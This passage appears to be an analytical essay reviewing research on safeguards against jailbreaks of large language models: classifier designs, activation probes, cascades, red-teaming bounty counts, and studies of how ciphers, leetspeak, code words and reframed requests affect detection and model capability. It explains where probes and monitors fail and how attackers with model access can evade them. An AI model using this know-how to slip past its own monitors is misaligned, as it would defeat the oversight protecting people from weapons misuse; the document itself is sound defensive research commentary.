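The difference is much smaller for jailbreaks that answered all eight questions. Participants found 5.8 of them per million queries against the older system and 4.4 against the exchange classifier. The difference in times is larger, but the 100 hours come from a single jailbreak, and participants reported their own hours. If the times for both systems followed the same exponential distribution, one result would be at least 3.7 times the average of four others in about 7% of cases. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage version took 33 hours to find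 on average, so the 100 hours may have been a fluke.

### More context or a larger classifier

The systems differed in which model they guarded, as well as in whether the classifier had the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models matters little, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. This is plausible, but Claude Opus 4 may have refused more requests by itself than Claude Sonnet 3.7, or followed complicated disguises better, and these effects would push the result in opposite directions.

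The size of the classifier is a bigger problem. The small model in the older system read only the answers. The new system replaced it with the larger Haiku 3.5 and also included the prompt, so any improvement could come from either change or both. Haiku 3.5 might have recognised more base64 and leetspeak than the small model even from the answers alone. The lower refusal rate doesn't show which change helped, since Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers also tend to raise fewer false alarms.

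Separating the effect of the classifier's size from the effect of reading the prompt would take two more systems, one with a small exchange classifier and one with Haiku 3.5 reading only the answers. Cunningham and colleagues did not report red-teaming either system, or how many of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older system used disguises that depended on the prompt. A larger output-only classifier might have caught them if most used something like base64, but an output-only classifier of any size would have missed many of them if most used code words.

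The argument about identical sentences therefore supports giving a classifier the prompt more strongly than the red-teaming counts do. It shows that some disguised answers cannot be judged without the prompt, but not how many successful jailbreaks depend on them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and it built both systems, set the thresholds and designed the grading. Government testers examined various versions of the classifiers, but Anthropic's summary of their work does not include an independent comparison of the two designs.

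Reading the answers with Haiku 3.5 made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run. Answers were only about 3% of the tokens in Sharma and colleagues' sample, so much of the extra cost probably came from producing a new score for every batch. Cunningham and colleagues then tried to use the expensive classifier on fewer conversations, first by running a cheaper one before it and later by using the guarded model's activations.

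## Since January 2026: monitoring activations during the answer

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing needed for the exchange classifier by putting a lighter classifier in front of it. The lighter one scores every conversation, and only those above a fairly low threshold go on to the second, which determines whether to refuse. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't bother the user, so the first classifier can be weaker and its threshold lower.

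In the first version, the second-stage classifier was built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage classifier was about a third as large and passed about 10% of traffic to the second. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the first uses about 0.33 and the escalated tenth adds 0.10, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though the newer second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three by itself. Any large further saving had to come from the first stage, and a linear probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the guarded model has already computed.

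### How the probe turns activations into a decision

The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, but over a very long list. Write *a*ₜ for the activations at token *t*, taken from every layer of the guarded model and joined end to end. The probe computes

*z*ₜ = *w*·*a*ₜ + *b*

The value *z*ₜ is a logit, so 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, 3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%.

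In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the list has 188,416 entries. Each entry takes one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single tokens sometimes get a high score for no good reason. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

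*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If every token in an answer scores −3 except one that scores 10, the average over a 16-token window containing that token is about −2.2. Windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens did worse.

As in Sharma and colleagues' training, the label covers the whole conversation, so an ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% on an opening such as "Put the" if it led to harmful and harmless text equally often. But a safeguard that checks an answer as it appears should keep the score low until the bread turns up. Cunningham and colleagues get this by giving the positions unequal weights in the loss:

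*L* = Σ *w*ₜ·BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), where *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ e^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability corresponding to *z̄*ₜ, *y* is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, BCE is the same penalty as before, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions *s*. The constant *τ* controls how unequal the weights are, and the researchers set it to 1. The table shows the calculation for a conversation with three positions.

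| | Logit −3 | Logit 0 | Logit 3 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.950 | |
| Penalty if the conversation is harmful | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Penalty if it is harmless | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 2.93 |

With equal weights, the total would be 1.26 in both cases. With these weights, a harmful conversation adds almost nothing to the loss as long as the probe scores some part of it high, so the probe can score the innocent opening low without a penalty. In a harmless conversation, a single high score dominates the loss, which is reasonable because one such mistake is enough to cut off an answer. In the researchers' comparison, this loss worked better than the one Sharma and colleagues used, which mixed the current score with the highest so far, and it worked best when combined with the averaging.

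Once the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window:

*m*ₜ = *γ*·*z*ₜ + (1 − *γ*)·*m*ₜ₋₁

The system then needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The constant *γ* sets how fast the average responds. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several Anthropic co-authors, uses a *γ* of 0.1. At that value, if an answer's logits jump from a steady −3 to a steady 3, the average takes seven tokens to rise above 0.

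### Why a probe might catch a code word

The two users described earlier both receive "Put the letter in the drawer at sunset", but one is planning a treasure hunt and the other is baking. The model's activations differ even though the text is the same, because the model computes them from the whole conversation, including any agreement that "letter" means bread. It presumably has to keep track of that agreement as it writes.

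An exchange classifier also has access to the agreement, but it must decode the answer itself, usually with a smaller model. The probe uses the guarded model's own decoding. If the model can write fluently in an obscure cipher, the probe doesn't need to decode the cipher, provided that harmful content in it produces activations similar enough to those for harmful content in plain English. This would largely close the gap in ability that worried Wei and colleagues.

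This explanation is plausible, but the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper doesn't test it. Cunningham and colleagues report one attack success rate for all their jailbreaks and don't break it down by disguise. He and colleagues reused about 7,000 harmful conversations from that paper and describe the collection as reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks, so disguised answers were probably common. But the published figures don't show whether the probe was better at detecting leetspeak, base64 or code words than a classifier that reads text.

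He and colleagues ran a more direct test on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on ordinary text, then applied it to the same kind of material in five character-level ciphers. At first the model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUC was about 0.60, not much better than guessing. They then trained the model to read the ciphers and applied the same probe without retraining it. The AUC rose to about 0.99, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

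This is the best evidence so far for the first claim of the near-neighbour hypothesis, that the activations keep the harmful meaning when the form changes. The ciphers were the same before and after, and only the model's understanding of them changed, so surface features of the text can't explain the improvement. However, a commercial filter may have to work at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and at that rate even a probe with an AUC of 0.99 can still miss a lot. None of the five ciphers was leetspeak, and none depended on an agreement earlier in the conversation.

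*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found much the same for requests. It covers the case where customers can train a company's model further on their own data, and so could teach it a cipher. Linear probes detected over 99% of the enciphered harmful requests and also worked on families of cipher that were not in their training data. At any given false-alarm rate, they caught more than a leading model told to watch for ciphers. One of the ciphers hides its message in lines of innocent poetry, so a check for odd-looking text would have been little use against it.

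In the same study, researchers could predict harm perfectly from at least 100 directions in representation space, all at right angles to one another. A linear probe measures only one direction, so a single probe might miss harmful requests that show up mainly in others.

Altered spelling disturbs a probe even when the model handles it easily. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, put typing errors into prompts for three models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A typo rotated the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. This is a big change, since two unrelated prompts differed by only about 35 degrees when compared at the end of the prompt. But it shrank to below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

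They then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A probe that used only the last token of the prompt caught 97.4% of the malicious ones. When each prompt contained about three small errors, mostly near the end, it caught 85.4%. A more complicated probe at the same position did no better. Averaging the activations over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9.

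| Where the probe looks | Loss with about three errors per prompt | Loss with a typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| All tokens, weighted by relevance | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| All tokens, equal weights | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |

Leetspeak resembles the last column more than the middle one, since it usually alters most of the words. It may be worse for a probe than either, because it also splits words into different tokens. David and colleagues excluded such cases when they measured the angles. A long answer in leetspeak might never contain ten normal tokens in a row, so the activations might never settle. But a probe that runs throughout the answer can use hundreds of positions instead of 16.

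Their best fix for the last-token probe was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the prompt, take the probe's reading at the end of that text, and remove the text before the model answers. This cut the loss to 0.6 points, while training the probe on prompts with typos cut it only to 3.7. The fix would be harder to use while the model is answering, because the system would have to insert the text repeatedly.

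There is also some evidence that probes depend too much on vocabulary. He et al. found that probes like Anthropic's raised false alarms on harmless conversations full of sensitive biological terms. They attribute this to the training loss function, which lets one very suspicious passage decide the outcome and so trains the probe to respond to telltale words. If those words produce much of the score, such a probe would probably miss an answer that replaces them with "food flavorings".

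The alternative averages the scores of the eight most suspicious windows in a conversation and penalises uneven scores when the conversation is harmless. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful conversations than the earlier kind of probe. Mistakes were still more common in long professional discussions packed with technical terms, and the method wasn't tested on code words.

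*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes ways to find out what a probe is responding to, for instance by checking its scores against the frequency of particular tokens or by cutting harmless questions short. It also suggests counting detections only among attempts that produced a harmful answer, because otherwise a disguise that garbles the model's output makes the probe look good. Running such tests on answers in agreed code words would give good evidence of whether the probe picks up the intended meaning.

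### The results on recorded jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They used only about a quarter of their training conversations, because using more didn't help. They tested the probe on roughly 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data.

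With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let about 1.4% of the jailbreaks succeed. It almost matched the classifier built on Haiku 4.5 and beat the classifier a third that size. Probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse.

This is a very good result for a method that uses so little compute, but three features of the test make it look somewhat better than it is. The researchers counted a jailbreak as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after some of the harmful text had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the jailbreaks' success rate. They also cut conversations to 20,000 tokens. Finally, they tested the probe on recorded conversations, so no attacker was adjusting a prompt in response to it. The probe also blocked more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. Calibrating it on everyday chats wouldn't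 reveal this.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. The combined score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's logits. Cunningham and colleagues picked the weights that did best on the test conversations, which normally makes a result look better than it is, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

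The improvement depends on the probe and the Haiku classifier making different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 2% of jailbreaks, using both still misses 2% when they always miss the same ones, but only 0.04% when their misses are independent. To see which case was closer to the truth, the researchers compared how the classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other.

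The probe draws on a different, larger model than the text classifier and was trained with a different loss, so the two would probably make different mistakes even on plain English. Lower agreement between them therefore doesn't by itself show that the probe detects intended meaning that the classifier can't decode.

### The production system

The version that Anthropic built for real use guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores the conversation as the answer appears. When its score passes a threshold, a Haiku 4.5 exchange classifier examines the conversation too, and the system combines the two logits:

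*z*(final) = 0.55·*z*(probe) + 0.45·*z*(classifier)

Some invented scores show the effect. Suppose a chemistry teacher's question gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a 33% probability of harm. A disguised answer gets 4 from the probe but only −1 from the classifier, which only partly decodes the disguise. Its combined logit is 2.2 − 0.45 = 1.75, or 85%. If the system refuses above 50%, it allows the teacher's question and blocks the disguised answer, which the classifier alone would have passed.

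If the probe's score stays below the first threshold, the exchange classifier never receives the conversation, even if it would easily have detected the harm. Anthropic therefore keeps that threshold low. During a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated cases. To avoid escalation, an attacker has to score lower than the top 5.5% of everyday use, which is harder than staying out of the top 0.05%.

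The system uses about 3.5% as much computing as the old pair of classifiers, and less than one-fortieth as much as running the exchange classifier on all traffic. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, puts the added computing at about 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Red-teamers then attacked the system under rules similar to those for the earlier systems. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No one got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

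| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% Poisson interval (own arithmetic) | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
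| Production system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of all the systems they evaluated, and it does have the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the production system were as easy to break as the two-stage cascade without a probe, it would have had at most one of their six vulnerabilities about half the time. The red-teaming therefore gives almost no evidence that the probe made the system harder to break.

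The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If the newer designs were no better and the vulnerabilities were independent, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time.

No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that answered every question in detail. But according to a footnote, which matters more to me than the counts, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when a bounty programme turns up no universal jailbreak, one is hard to find under those conditions, but a determined group may still find one. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the same experts tried the production system, so Anthropic's statement that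 "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" is encouraging but may only mean that experts like these haven't tried.

### Whether refusals really fell

Anthropic describes the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But 0.38% is a poor baseline, because it was an increase in refusals rather than a total rate, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the production system refuses about a third less.

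The probe-based system refuses more queries than the two intermediate systems. It would refuse about 500 in a million, compared with about 380 for the exchange classifier and about 360 for the two-stage cascade. The probe could be the reason, since it raises extra false alarms on scientific questions. But the difference could also have nothing to do with the probe, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. The rates also cover different periods: the probe-based system's 0.05% comes from the December trial, while the paper attributes the other rates to the first week after each system went into service.

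The announcement also calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The distinction may not change the number much, because real attempts to get weapons information are so rare. Still, under the paper's definition, a system that caught more attackers would have a higher refusal rate.

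Even so, for a company that serves millions of people, an eightfold cut in cost compared with the two-stage cascade seems worth 140 extra refusals per million, though a chemist who keeps running into those refusals might disagree.

### Google's probes and unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind worked on the same idea for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes checked only the user's input, so the paper doesn't directly test disguised answers, but it provides considerable evidence about how probes perform on text unlike their training data, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

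The researchers trained mainly on short prompts and tested on several other kinds. The table compares a simple linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the design they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

| Test | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
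| Attacks missed, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed, several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks missed, requests retold as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, very long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a short harmful passage can still raise the score.

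Taking the highest score can flag ordinary prompts, because a million-token prompt has so many windows that one could score high by accident. One of the designs tested wrongly flagged 82% of the very long ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts also fixed the misses, but made training 22 times as expensive.

Of the designs Google tested, a linear probe with a moving average was closest to Anthropic's. It missed 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but wrongly flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The comparison is loose because Google's version used one layer and was trained without Anthropic's weighted loss. Harmless cybersecurity questions also look a lot like harmful ones. Still, the results suggest that a test on conversations cut to 20,000 tokens leaves out a difficult case. Anthropic's trial on real traffic is somewhat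 reassuring about false alarms in longer conversations, but it can't show how many jailbreaks the probe missed in them.

For code words, the stories are the most relevant test. Google's researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as a natural part of a story, so the harm was present in ordinary English. The selected probe missed twice as many of these requests as Flash did when it read the text, which suggests that access to activations doesn't automatically reveal the intended meaning. One possible reason is that these probes ran only on the prompt, before the model had started to write an answer. A probe that runs during the answer may have a clearer signal, because the model is then working on the actual problem.

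Google's researchers also use a cascade, but with two thresholds. They use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send only the cases in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Anthropic's system sends everything with a high score to the second stage, which is more cautious if a probe can be confidently wrong about a conversation full of technical terms, as He and colleagues found.

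Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes now running in Gemini for ordinary users. They are more cautious than Anthropic about determined attackers, and write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The typo study of David and colleagues had a similar result on a smaller scale. When they trained and tested their probes on a mixture of 29 public datasets, the AUC was 0.998. It fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, when they tested on a dataset left out of training, even without typos. Anthropic tested its probe on new attackers but the same subjects, and the probe's training data had been through several rounds of red-teaming. I expect its 1.4% to hold up reasonably well against more jailbreaks of the kinds Anthropic already knows, but much less well against a new kind.

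### Are internal states harder to manipulate?

Anthropic argues that a user can craft a prompt to trick the model's final output, but that "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for safeguards, recommends using activation monitors alongside text filters. It makes the weaker claim that these monitors are harder to bypass "in many cases", because they are tied to the model's understanding of what it is writing.

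*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, ICLR 2026), which He and colleagues cite, showed that attackers with access to a model's internals can defeat such monitors, though this sometimes reduces the model's performance.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern attackers with different access. Someone using Claude through a website can't read its activations or the probe's weights. They learn only whether the system stopped the answer, and after a refusal they can't tell whether the probe or the exchange classifier had the higher score. Attacking with so little information is slow, and 1,736 hours of it produced one high-risk vulnerability. An attacker with the weights of both the model and the probe can calculate which changes to a prompt would lower the score. If the model is openly available, attackers hardly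 need to evade the probe, since anyone who runs the model can leave the probe out.

The claim is still too strong as Anthropic states it. A user changes the model's activations with every word, and David and colleagues turned them by 50 degrees with a typo. But an attacker has to keep the averaged score low for the whole answer while the model still represents enough of the harmful content to write something useful, which is harder. If the probe's score and the model's understanding of the subject depend on the same activations, lowering the score should also impair that understanding, which would fit the loss of performance that Bailey and colleagues sometimes found. If the probe has mostly learned vocabulary, the attacker can easily lower the score by choosing other words.

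Customers who are allowed to train a model on their own data fall between these two groups, because they can alter its internals but not read them. The probes in the 2025 fine-tuning study did well against such customers, but the customers in the study only wanted to teach the model a cipher and did not try to fool a probe. He and colleagues say their own tests also left out attackers who know about the probe and try to keep its score down.

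## Up to late 2026: what newer models changed

A stronger model reads and writes disguised text with fewer mistakes, so its disguised answers are more useful to an attacker. It may also be better able to recognize the purpose of the disguise and refuse to answer. These effects work against each other, and companies have also been changing the classifiers around their models.

A simple product keeps the three apart. Let *c* be the share of jailbreak attempts that the model answers, *m* the share of those answers that its classifiers miss, and *q* the share of its normal accuracy that it keeps under the jailbreak. The value of an average attempt to the attacker is then roughly

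*U* = *c*·*m*·*q*

| Invented example | *c* | *m* | *q* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.024 |
| Newer model, same classifiers | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| Newer model, better classifiers | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

In this example, the newer model refuses more often but gives better answers when it complies, so attackers gain slightly until the classifiers improve. The three factors aren't independent in practice. A disguise that classifiers can't read is often hard for the model too, so a high *m* tends to go with a low *q*. Researchers have measured *q* repeatedly since 2024, but they know much less about how *c* has changed for disguised requests.

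### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Many early papers counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. One of them claimed that translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a stricter score:

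score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a grading model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1. A reply that is fairly convincing (0.75) but has few specifics (0.25) scores 0.5. The older method would have counted it as a complete success.

Souly and colleagues tested how 37 jailbreaks affect a model's ability by applying them where the model had no reason to refuse. In one test they sent harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had removed its safety training. In the other they asked GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. In both, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to damage the answers most. Part of that correlation may come from how the researchers detected refusals, which was by searching for typical phrases.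 A garbled reply contains no such phrase, so a jailbreak that merely confused the models would have appeared to reduce refusals while also making the answers worse.

A grader can't easily check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to turn down mathematics or biology, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked the answers that came back. Their "jailbreak tax" is a relative capability cost:

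capability cost = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy figure excludes refusals, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still show only a small drop in accuracy. Some of the eight jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, while one that has another model rewrite the request cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. They reworded school math problems to mention harmful things, without changing the sums. The odd wording might itself have made the problems harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form. Two of the jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaking lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

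None of the eight jailbreaks used leetspeak or a cipher. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised the answer and also split the question into pieces, using Claude Opus 4 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% without an attack to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, relative drops of 56% and 34%.

Those percentages understate the damage, because the questions have four options and guessing gets 25% right. Opus 4 normally scored 49.2 points above guessing. The more damaging attack cut that margin to 7.3 points, a loss of about 85%, and the other attack cut it by about half.

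These figures measure the model's ability on harmless questions and don't show whether its classifiers would have stopped the attacks. Both disguises could be decoded from the answer alone, so the results don't cover agreed code words, which might reduce the model's ability less because it can keep writing ordinary English. Cunningham and colleagues took the difference between the two attacks as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

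Customers who are allowed to train a model further may already be able to avoid most of the loss. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) claim to have taught models a coded form of communication with a loss of under 5%. They also report that activation probes substantially improve the defence.

### The same jailbreaks on five Claude models

By 2026 the loss of capability had become much smaller in the strongest models, even without extra training. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's models. Nineteen used ciphers, and most of the 28 came from people who had been attacking Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers tested the models on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, four on biology and the fifth GPQA Diamond. They tried ten wordings of each question and kept the best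 result, reasoning that an attacker would also look for the wording that worked best. They did the same for the models without a jailbreak.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average of 28 jailbreaks | Average capability cost, five tests (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
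| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The "maximum thinking" setting lets a model reason at length before it answers. With this setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

Most of the loss that remained at the top came from one test, on planning how to clone DNA. Longer thinking raised normal accuracy on that test from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised accuracy under jailbreaks only from 62.7% to 73.2%, which is about 25% below normal. The average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. The cloning questions contain long procedures, which become extremely long when a cipher replaces every letter. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with 1,300 to 2,300 on the other tests.

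The researchers used the same leetspeak disguise on every model. They describe leetspeak, base64 and Morse code as "effectively solved" by the more capable models, but a few of the more elaborate ciphers stayed difficult for all of them. The researchers also read transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between success in decoding a cipher and success on the question. So the improvement seems to come largely from being better at reading disguised text, which Wei and colleagues had said in 2023 they expected of larger models.

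In the transcripts, Opus 4.5 also decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic built the exchange classifier in its production system on Haiku 4.5. The classifier's extra training may have taught it some of those ciphers, and it can flag text it cannot decode. But the gap in ability between a model and its filter evidently still exists, even between models of the same generation. A probe on the guarded model's own activations is supposed to close that gap.

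Nikolić and colleagues had come to a different conclusion about stronger models. When they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger ones lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. The kind of jailbreak probably explains much of the disagreement. A cipher keeps every letter of the question, so a model that reads it perfectly loses nothing. When another model rewrites the question to make it more persuasive, it may drop a number or change a condition, and no amount of ability on the reader's side will bring that back. (The researchers did instruct the rewriting model in some of their tests to leave the question itself alone, but it may not always have obeyed.)

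The two studies also differ on whether performance drops more on harder questions. In the Claude models, the average performance loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, but 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling biology facts. In the Llama models, the loss was no greater on competition problems than on school mathematics. Zhu and colleagues call their pattern suggestive because it rests on only five tests, which also differ in other ways.

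### Reading in code and working in code

Those results are mainly about disguised questions. The leetspeak jailbreak alters only the question, and the researchers list only eight of the 28 jailbreaks as also getting the model to disguise its answer. The test scores a single letter, A to D, and in half of the ten wordings the model gives that letter in reply to a follow-up in plain English. A model could do well on this test and still be bad at writing three pages of instructions in leetspeak.

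Other work suggests writing is the harder part. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models have trouble reasoning in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. A model that reasons in plain English first and encodes only the result might avoid that difficulty.

In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 that had been trained not to refuse. They used open-ended biology tasks that required many steps, tool use and delegating work to other copies of the model. At first, the model decoded the request once and did everything else in plain English, which any monitor could have read. When instructed to keep its work encoded throughout, it lost an average of 40% of its capability across nine jailbreaks, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions.

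| Measure | Result on the longer tasks |
|---|---|
| Score without a jailbreak | 58.6% |
| Average capability cost, nine jailbreaks | 40.0% |
| Capability cost with ROT13 | 1.7% |
| Capability cost with Morse code | 60.7% |
| Share of turns that stayed in code, by cipher | 27.5% to 76.5% |

Strong models had hardly any trouble with Morse code in a question, but this model's score fell by more than half when it had to keep working in Morse. It also kept slipping back into plain English, so a text filter would have had plenty of readable text to check. However, the experiment used only 30 tasks for each jailbreak. The four jailbreaks without a cipher also lowered the score by more than 10% each, so the cipher can't be the whole reason for the drop.

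Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't assume jailbreaks will make its answers worse. This seems right, and Anthropic deserves credit for advice that makes its own job harder. The researchers note, however, that most of the jailbreaks in their set don't get past the company's current classifiers. Their accuracy figures are for the models alone, without the classifiers.

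### Whether models refuse disguised requests

A model that reads leetspeak perfectly can also recognise the harmful request in it. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested three models from competing companies: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sort defences by whether they act on the request or on the answer, and by whether they respond to its wording ("literal") or its purpose ("intent"). This gives four "checkpoints", and the researchers designed techniques to get past each:

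- For the wording of the request, they used leetspeak, split the text into parts, or chose less direct words.
- For its purpose, they added a respectable reason for asking.
- For the wording of the answer, they asked for an unusual format and milder vocabulary.
- For the purpose of the answer, they turned the question around, so that a useful reply would look like advice on prevention or an account of past events.

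The test used 81 harmful requests from four public collections, each sent plain and in up to 13 altered forms. That made 1,104 prompts per model, each a single message with no conversation before it. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies on four levels: 0 for a full refusal, 1/3 for a partial leak, 2/3 for a leak of most of the information, and 1 for a full answer.

The average of these grades is a weighted attack success rate. For example, if six of ten replies are refusals, three leak most of the information and one answers in full, the ordinary success rate is 10% and the weighted rate is 30%. The table gives the ordinary rate, with the weighted rate in brackets.

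| What the technique was meant to get past | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 2% (7%) | 2% (7%) | 11% (21%) |
| Checks on the request's wording | 3% (10%) | 3% (8%) | 12% (22%) |
| Checks on the request's purpose | 7% (62%) | 3% (45%) | 33% (72%) |
| Checks on the answer's wording | 61% (87%) | 24% (51%) | 34% (78%) |
| Checks on the answer's purpose | 47% (82%) | 39% (80%) | 33% (78%) |

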